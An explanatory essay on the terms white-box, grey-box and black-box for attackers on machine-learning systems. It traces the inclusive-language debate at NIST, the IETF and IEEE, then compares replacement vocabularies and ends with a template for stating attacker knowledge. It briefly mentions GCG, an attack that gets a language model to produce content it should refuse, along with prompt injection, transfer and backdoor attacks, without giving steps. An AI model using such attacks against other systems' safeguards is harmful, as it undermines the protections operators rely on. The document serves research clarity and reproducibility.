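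NISTIR 8366 soon influenced the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards and had been arguing about terminology at length. On 11 May 2021 its steering group, the IESG (2021), encouraged contributors to follow the guidance. On the same day Eggert (2021), who then chaired the IETF, told NIST in *IETF use of NISTIR8366* that the IETF community strongly supported adopting the guidance instead of writing its own. Eggert also planned to abandon a proposed working group on terminology, and told its mailing list so in *TERM & NISTIR 8366*.

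Knodel and ten Oever began campaigning for a change in IETF language before 2020, but their draft never became IETF policy. The last version appeared in August 2023 and has since expired. The summary on the IETF's website describes the draft as a record of the debate that represents only Knodel and ten Oever's views.

In 2025, NIST changed the heading of one section of its author instructions from "Inclusive Language", used in 2021, to "Plain Language", and removed the advice against using "black" to mean bad. The section was last updated on 27 January that year. The examples have changed much less. NIST still suggests "allowlist" for "whitelist", and still leaves the black-box sentence unchanged, with "opaque box" as an option. NIST has removed its comment about negativity from that entry, which now has no suggested edits.

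NIST also withdrew NISTIR 8366. On 27 February 2025 the IESG updated its link to the document, which now leads to an archived copy. By early June, IETF members were discussing the withdrawal on their mailing lists. NIST has also marked a 2022 paper by Miller on the same subject as withdrawn. The IESG's statement is still active, so the IETF still recommends the withdrawn guidance.

Other organisations moved in the opposite direction. On 19 June 2025 the standards board of the engineering association IEEE approved a standard for inclusive technical language, which IEEE (2025) lists as active. Knodel (2025), in *IEEE Std 3400-2025*, says the standard sets requirements for all IEEE standards, policies and reports, and deprecates terms such as "whitelist/blacklist" and "master/slave".

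The withdrawal made little difference to the box terms, because NISTIR 8366 had never recommended replacing them. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning uses all three terms. In June 2026 the Inclusive Naming Initiative still recommended no change for "blackbox".

### Does renaming displace larger changes?

Some critics of renaming want more racial justice in the profession. Digital Trends reported that, during the Black Hat dispute, hackers who shared that aim warned of a "huge danger that we waste the moment shuffling words around". They wanted conferences to invite more Black speakers, and companies to pay for scholarships and training. Brian Anderson, an information security analyst, agreed that careless terminology does harm, but thought it performative to change names while ignoring the cost of attending and the mostly white speaker list. Anderson asked who would benefit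 from the change, and how.

One answer is that an organisation can do both, because changing a word takes little effort. The column in Communications of the ACM suggests that avoiding a dozen terms is a small burden to accept in case the research is right. Filippo Valsorda, a developer of the Go programming language, took a similar view when replacing "whitelist", "blacklist" and "master/slave" in Go. According to Built In, Valsorda did not want "yet another debate" when it was clear that the words hurt some people.

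In practice, the debates have been a far greater burden than the edits. NIST took almost a year to get from the first emails to the published guidance, with a team of twelve, an internal meeting of 125 people and two rounds of comments. Knodel and ten Oever, who wanted the IETF to change its vocabulary, concluded that the long discussion had done harm, because the racism that surfaced in it drove people away. The debates therefore do use up attention, but opponents of a change use up as much of it as supporters do. The critics whom Digital Trends quotes warn that renaming can take the place of more useful plans, but they don't name an organisation where this happened.

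Knodel's account of the years after 2020 gives some support to each side. People clearly did not lose interest after the early work on words, since the campaign grew from one draft into a cross-industry initiative and then an IEEE standard, but each stage produced more work on words.

This reply is a stronger argument against replacing the box terms than against replacing "blacklist". Replacing the box terms would probably have less social benefit, since the initiative set up to find biased terms has cleared them, and it would be more disruptive, since thousands of papers use them. Anderson's question about who benefits has a better answer if the aim of replacing them is to help people understand.

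### What a colour tells a newcomer

NIST's 2025 revision shows that writers can make the same edit for different reasons. *AUTH48 and "Guidance for NIST Staff on Using Inclusive Language"* (Moonesamy, 2025) quotes Jay Daley as suggesting that authors might accept "plain and precise" as a reason more readily than "inclusive". The argument that the colour labels are hard to understand has nothing to do with race, and would apply equally to the labels red-box and blue-box.

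The simplest argument against the colour words is that readers can't tell from them what the attacker knows. That is true, but most technical terms, including "poisoning", need an explanation, and people learn them.

A stronger version of this argument is that the colour words will mislead newcomers most about how attackers compare. White, grey and black suggest a single scale of knowledge, but many pairs of attackers cannot be ranked on one.

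The metaphor is also odd, because a white box is no easier to see into than a black one. Some software testers prefer "glass-box" or "clear-box" for this reason. The Inclusive Naming Initiative defends "whitebox" as a word for transparency, but nothing in the word conveys that. Wiener's white box did not need to be transparent, because its builders already knew the plan. IEEE's *Inclusive language*, an overview of the subject, warns more generally that readers who have to decode a metaphor may get it wrong.

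Readers are most likely to confuse the colour words with the hat terms. Someone who has learned that a white hat attacks with permission could easily take a "white-box attack" for an authorised one. The phrase would still make sense, so the reader might not notice the error for some time. Explaining the terms should clear up the confusion, and an odd metaphor does little harm to people who already know what it means.

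Colour words can also be harder for readers from other language backgrounds. IEEE points out that these readers may not associate white with permission and black with denial, so "allowlist" and "denylist" are clearer to them. In 2021 NIST made a similar point about idioms rooted in a particular region or period. "Black box" differs somewhat because it has close equivalents in other languages. The French *boîte noire*, like the English term, is also the everyday name for an aircraft's flight recorder, although a flight recorder, unlike the model in a black-box attack, is designed so that investigators can read what is inside it.

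Readers from neighbouring fields may have more trouble than beginners, because they already know another meaning of the word and have no reason to look it up. A cryptographer will expect a grey-box attacker to measure something like power consumption. A policy adviser may think a black-box attack targets a model that nobody can explain. Marques's question on the mailing list is a small sign of the same problem. It may only have been a request for context, but even people who review technical terms needed that context to discuss "graybox".

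The main argument for keeping the colour words is that they are already established. NIST warns in its current instructions that replacing agreed technical terms with plain language can make a text harder to understand. INCITS warns that changing a widely used term in a single document may make that document less clear without reducing use of the term elsewhere. When CompTIA changed its terms, for example, a forum member called JDMurray told exam candidates to learn the new names even though they were not standard. Those candidates would still need the old names to read almost any research on the subject. Another forum member expected the list to change again and cause more confusion.

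To reduce this burden, INCITS recommends that authors introduce the new term as an alias, use it throughout, and mention the old one once with a note that it is deprecated. It also recommends that they find the document that contains the main definition and try to change the term there, so that the rest of the field can follow. The box labels have no such document, since they are missing even from the glossary of NIST's taxonomy.

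Authors can also describe the attacker instead of using a label. Knodel and ten Oever ask why anyone would use a metaphor when a direct description is "both succinct and clear". This is easy with lists, because "allowlist" is as short as "whitelist" and needs hardly any explanation. An attacker takes longer to describe, for example as one who "has the weights and the word list, lacks the training messages and can send ten test messages a day". Almost anyone can understand that description, but an author who refers to the attacker forty times will want a shorter name, and will have to define it.

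## The proposed replacements compared

People who want to replace the colour words have proposed three kinds of substitute. One keeps the old categories but renames them, for example to "open box" and "closed box". Another describes the attacker's knowledge as perfect, limited or zero. The third replaces the single label with a list of what the attacker has.

A good substitute should distinguish attackers whom an operator would have to stop in different ways. Four of them make a useful test:

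- **The collector** has all the training data but can't query the model and doesn't have its weights.
- **The customer** can query a language model and see log-probabilities, but otherwise knows only what the model is for.
- **The insider** knows everything about the model and its training, but doesn't know about the defence around it.
- **The downloader** has a copy of an open-weight model but not its training data.

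An operator can restrict the customer by limiting queries. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that transfer attacks need no queries or parameters, only training data, which typically comes from public sources, so a query limit does not stop the collector. The insider becomes a threat once someone mentions the defence, and the operator cannot take the weights back from the downloader.

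The colour labels describe these attackers poorly. The insider would be white-box under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, grey-box under Ramirez and colleagues', and black-box under the one in *Keep It Real* (2025), which tests defences that clean up an image by compressing it before classification. In that paper, a black-box attacker doesn't know that a defence exists but may still calculate the classifier's gradients.

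Recent papers disagree on whether someone who downloads a public model has white-box or grey-box knowledge. Duddu and colleagues use downloaded public models as their example of white-box knowledge. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, counts attackers and defenders as white-box only if they have the training data. It classes everything that is neither white-box nor black-box as grey-box, and its first example is a defender who has the weights but not the data.

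### New names for the same categories

"Open box" and "closed box" have some support in current attack research. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, study attacks that find a misleading image by trying many candidates, without using the model's gradient. In a footnote, they call the open and closed terms "more appropriate" than the usual white and black, but don't explain why. The WiCyS list has a similar pair, "open testing" and "closed testing". Neither pair has a replacement for "grey box".

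Roith and colleagues call an attack open-box if it requires full knowledge of the architecture and weights. They call all other attacks closed-box, including those that query the target and those that transfer from another model. The collector and the customer are therefore both closed-box attackers. To describe their own setting, Roith and colleagues had to add that the attacker queries the target itself and sees its full output instead of only the chosen class. Readers need those two details, which would have been just as informative after "black-box".

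Replacing "black-box" with "closed-box" also would not prevent researchers from mislabelling their setting. According to Wu and Cao, some papers on membership inference claim a black-box setting when they use a grey-box one.

"Open box" can also be confusing, because AI researchers already use "open" and "closed" to describe what a developer publishes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its architecture and enough code to run it. A closed model takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure. The paper notes that people may also call this a fully "black-box" model, which makes it even easier to confuse what a developer publishes with what an attacker knows.

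Someone reading quickly could easily mistake "open-box attack" for an attack on an open-weight or open-source model. The term describes what the attacker uses, which can differ from what the developer has published. Researchers often download an open-weight model and test an attack that uses only its answers, which would be a closed-box attack on an open model. If an employee steals the weights of a commercial chatbot and uses them to calculate gradients, that is an open-box attack on a closed model.

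"Glass box", "clear box" and "opaque box" avoid that confusion, but "glass box" already has another meaning in AI. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) uses it for systems that auditors can understand by inspecting their coefficients. The four-word spam filter is a glass box in this sense, even if the spammer has no access to its weights. The same typology uses "black-box" for systems whose learned logic even experts can't usefully inspect. "Black-box" can therefore refer to either access or explainability, and replacing "white-box" with "glass-box" would give a second term the same ambiguity.

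The "environment" terms that JDMurray reported from CompTIA ("known", "partially known" and "unknown") are the easiest of the new names to understand, and they suit penetration testing, where the tester attacks a whole network of machines, accounts and software. They suit attacks on a model less well, because an attacker who has downloaded a chatbot's model has every weight but may know nothing about the hidden prompt and input filter around it. "Known environment" would be the wrong description of what that attacker knows.

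"Environment" also has a technical meaning for AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* uses it for the outside world that an agent reads from and acts on, and lists it as the least trusted source of instructions. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page attacks through the environment. Calling this an "unknown-environment attack" because the attacker doesn't know the agent's weights would confuse almost anyone in the field.

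### Naming the amount of knowledge

"Perfect", "limited" and "zero" knowledge have a clear advantage over any "box" label, because a newcomer can tell that they refer to knowledge. Biggio and Roli used them alongside the colours, and several later papers on evasion and poisoning have adopted them.

"Zero knowledge" is still a poor name, since Biggio and Roli themselves accept that it is never literally true. The phrase also has another meaning in cryptography, where one party uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs have uses in machine learning too, for instance to show that a company ran a particular model without disclosing its weights, so a "zero-knowledge attack" could mean an attack on the proof.

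"Perfect" is nearly as unreliable. Biggio and Roli's list of components leaves out defences, so the insider has perfect knowledge by their list but zero knowledge in Carlini and colleagues' sense. The ordinary meanings of the two terms don't suggest that both could describe the same person.

"Limited" covers everyone in between, as "grey-box" does. The collector has the data but not the model, and the downloader has the reverse, yet both have limited knowledge.

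### Describing the attacker without a single label

Researchers usually drop the single label so that they can compare results. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. They found that the studies used "black-box" for a service that returns only labels, one that returns predictions with explanations, and one that returns the model's full gradient for each input. They conclude that the term alone is incomplete.

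If the mail server explained each of the spam filter's decisions by listing how much each word on its list counts towards the score, a single message would reveal the weights of all four words. If the server also returned the score, the same message would reveal the constant. With scores alone, the spammer needed five messages. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attacker copying a neural network that recognises handwritten digits needed 10 gradient queries for the copy to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. The model's parameters were hidden in both cases, so both attackers fit common definitions of black-box.

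Oksuz and colleagues replace the label with six entries: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, the predictions returned, how the attacker obtains explanations, other data and knowledge, and the number and type of queries. They also ask authors to state whose record an explanation concerns. For example, an attacker may be reading an explanation of their own loan application, or one shared by or stolen from another customer. A limit on queries would not help against shared or stolen explanations.

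Separate entries make it possible to measure one advantage at a time:

gain from explanations = success with explanations − success without them

This works only if the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries stay the same. Oksuz and colleagues note that many studies also change something else, such as the query strategy, so readers can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

Duddu and colleagues use seven entries to describe attackers who work together. Three concern knowledge and access: what the attacker knows about the model, how often they can query it, and how much their data overlaps with the training data. The other four are the attacker's role, goal, willingness to break the rules of that role, and ability to adjust the attack in response to the model's answers. The colour words remain in the entry for model knowledge, which also records whether black-box and grey-box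 attackers see labels, the top few scores or all scores.

Duddu and colleagues assume that every attacker knows the defences, as is normal in computer security, and use "naïve" for an attacker who lacks this knowledge. They also object to how machine learning researchers use "adaptive", which often means that the attacker knows about the defence. They follow the older security usage, in which an adaptive attacker changes later queries in response to earlier answers. Even a detailed description can therefore mislead if readers understand its terms differently.

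#### Lists of ones and zeros

A more compact method is to record each kind of access as 1 or 0. Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Position*, propose this for watermarks in 3D scenes, which are hidden marks that can show who leaked a copy. They argue that unstated assumptions about access make methods hard to compare and security claims hard to reproduce. Their list has seven entries, in this order: the original scene, the marked scene, the program that adds the mark, the program that detects it, queries to the detector, queries to the viewer, and the secret key. Three of their black-box attackers look like this:

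| Attacker | Access |
|---|---|
| rebroadcasts pictures from an online viewer | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0] |
| has only a leaked video | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] |
| keeps submitting edited clips to the detector | [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0] |

Deng and colleagues keep the colours as names for groups of lists and rank every grey-box attacker above every black-box one, but their notation contradicts this ranking. A grey-box attacker who has bought a marked scene but can't query the detector is written [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The black-box attacker in the last row of the table can query the detector but has no scene, so neither attacker has everything the other has. The ones and zeros also can't show how many queries an attacker may send, even though Deng and colleagues want the detector's operator to limit them.

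*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes attackers with four flags. One means that the attacker can see the trained model, another, called `black_box`, means that they can query it, and the other two mean that they can insert material during training or use. There is no flag for having the training data or knowing the defence, so an insider who has this knowledge gets the same description as someone who has only downloaded the model.

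### Testing the proposals on the four attackers

The table applies each proposal to the four attackers. The list that JDMurray posted gives CompTIA's terms without definitions, so the table uses NIST's definitions of the corresponding colours.

| Proposal | Collector | Customer | Insider | Downloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or closed box (Roith and colleagues) | closed | closed | open | open |
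| Known, partially known or unknown environment | partially known | unknown | partially known | partially known |
| Perfect, limited or zero knowledge (Biggio and Roli) | limited | zero | perfect | limited |
| Four flags (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*) | none | can query | can see the model | can see the model |
| List of components (Biggio and Roli) | (D, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | (D, X, f, w) | (D̂, X, f, w) |
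| Six entries (Oksuz and colleagues) | training data, no output | log-probabilities | parameters and training data | parameters |
| Seven entries (Duddu and colleagues) | no model access, all the data | black-box, top scores | white-box, all the data | white-box, none of the data |
| Four categories (Fenaux and Kerschbaum) | training data | scores | all except the defence | parameters |

None of the three sets of labels distinguishes all four attackers, but each of the last four descriptions does. The test is too easy in one respect, though. Biggio and Roli's list of components distinguishes the insider from the other three attackers, but not from an attacker who does know about the defence.

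A harder test changes one fact about each attacker and asks whether the description changes too:

| Proposal | Collector can now query | Customer now sees only labels | Insider learns of the defence | Downloader gets the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or closed box | no | no | no | no |
| Known, partially known or unknown environment | no | no | yes | yes |
| Perfect, limited or zero knowledge | no | no | no | yes |
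| Four flags | yes | no | no | no |
| List of components | no | no | no | yes |
| Six entries | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Seven entries | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Four categories | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(The last column assumes that the training data were the only thing the downloader lacked.)

The environment terms do better here than the knowledge terms only because NIST's definition of white-box requires complete knowledge, including knowledge of the defence. The term "white-box" would have given the same result. With Carlini and colleagues' definition, the answer in the last column would be "no".

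Fenaux and Kerschbaum's four categories for ranking attackers are the only proposal to pass every part of the test, but they aren't the best choice for every paper. They cover attacks on image classifiers and leave out the attacker's role, which is essential in a poisoning attack. They also don't distinguish a service that returns the top twenty scores from one that returns all of them, although that difference can determine how much of a language model an attacker can copy.

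Duddu and colleagues' proposal fails only the column on defences. This is deliberate, because they expect every attacker to know the defences. A paper that tests an attacker who does not know them could use the proposal's entries and add one sentence to say so. Oksuz and colleagues' entries would need the same addition.

### What switching would cost

Any new term makes papers harder to find. Someone who searches only for "closed-box attack" will miss most of the earlier research on the subject. A search of titles, abstracts and keywords for "black-box attack" will also miss the paper by Roith and colleagues, which doesn't use "black-box" in any of those fields. Authors can largely solve this by listing both terms as keywords. Search engines that match meanings as well as exact words may also help, but a researcher compiling a systematic review normally has to publish the exact search terms.

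A company that follows a published standard such as NIST's taxonomy, which uses the colour words, has to translate any test report that uses other terms, and the categories may not match. Roith and colleagues' closed-box attackers include people who have training data and attack by transfer. NIST would call many of them grey-box, because its black-box attacker has no information about the training. Replacing every "closed" with "black" would therefore mislabel these attackers, although the report would look as if it followed the standard.

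Readers would also have to know both vocabularies for some years. Roith and colleagues already write "open- or white-box attacks" when they introduce methods that use gradients. The reminder adds only two words, but readers would need it for as long as the older papers mattered, and the changeover has barely started. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared in October, still defines its attackers as black-box, grey-box and white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, uses all three colours in its title.

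These drawbacks are about the same for every new set of names, but the benefits differ. People who object to the colour words may prefer "closed box", and newcomers can understand "unknown environment" more easily. Neither term gives an expert more information than "black box" does, so someone who mainly wants to make results comparable would face all the drawbacks of switching for almost no benefit.

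Describing the attacker avoids most of these drawbacks, because an author can add the description without removing the old term. Older papers stay easy to find, and the report still matches the standard. The main drawback is that the description takes up space. The author must also decide what the attacker knows, but they should do that anyway.

### Keeping a label and defining it

The obvious compromise is to keep a familiar label and define it where it first appears. *Baiting AI* (2026) does this unusually well. It studies an attacker who interferes with industrial equipment by delaying messages between the controller and the plant. Under the heading "Grey-Box Knowledge (precise)", it specifies that the attacker:

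- knows which families of detector the plant uses and how they usually prepare their data, but not their weights, thresholds or training data
- has recordings of normal operation from a similar process, without any labelled attacks
- sees at most one unreliable alert signal per second, and never the detector's scores
- can delay messages within limits but can't change their contents

The paper gives reproducibility as its reason for this detail. It also says what would make the attacker black-box (no background information and no alert signal) or white-box (access to the detector's full weights and thresholds). Another team could reconstruct the experiment from this description even if they disagreed with the label "grey-box".

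A definition can also be too brief to help. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* defines each colour in one sentence and usefully lists limits on queries, computing power and time separately. Its white-box attacker has the architecture, parameters and training data. The paper says this level of access is needed to compute gradients for GCG, an attack that finds text that makes a language model produce content it should refuse. But computing gradients requires the parameters, not the training data, so the downloader can run GCG without being a white-box attacker under the paper's definition.

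A short label is most useful in titles and tables, where a full description won't fit. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine learning systems, lists one attack as "Black-Box Interactive Decision-Based Clean-Label Attack", followed by a note in brackets that the attacker uses surrogate data and gets feedback while the model is in service. The name tells an expert a good deal, but fitting so much into it makes it too long for conversation.

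A title usually needs only the most important assumption, and the rest can go in the text. "Label-only" means that the attacker sees only the model's predicted labels, and "query-free" means that the attacker never contacts the target. Both terms are shorter than "black-box setting" and harder to misunderstand.

The weakness of the compromise is that people who compare results tend to keep the label and drop the definition. Authors can reduce this risk by putting the most important facts beside the number. "20% success with 10,000 label queries" will stay much clearer when copied than "20% black-box success", and a reader who sees it next to a result for unlimited queries will know that the two aren't comparable.

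### A template for stating what an attacker knows

Two or three sentences are enough for most papers:

> The attacker wants to [goal] and can change [inputs, training data or something else], within [limits]. They know the training data, features, algorithm, parameters and defences [exactly, partly or not at all, stated for each]. They can send [number] queries and see [output].

Writing "none" is clearer than leaving an item out, because readers can't tell whether the attacker lacks a missing item or the author forgot to list it. If the attacker has partial knowledge of an item, the author should say which part.

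The three spammers from the earlier example can serve as a test. Each wants to deliver a message that contains "prize" and "click", and can only add words to it. The earlier description left open whether the first spammer had seen the training messages. The template requires an answer, and here it is "none", meaning that the first spammer had seen no training messages.

| | First spammer | Second spammer | Third spammer |
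|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | none | none, but has mail from another source | none |
| Features | all four words | all four words | knows only that the filter probably reads the text; has 500 office words to try |
| Algorithm | linear formula | linear formula | none |
| Parameters | all five | none; estimates them with a surrogate | none |
| Defences | none in place | none in place | none in place |
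| Queries | none | none | none |
| Short name | "has the weights" | "has the word list" | "has neither" |
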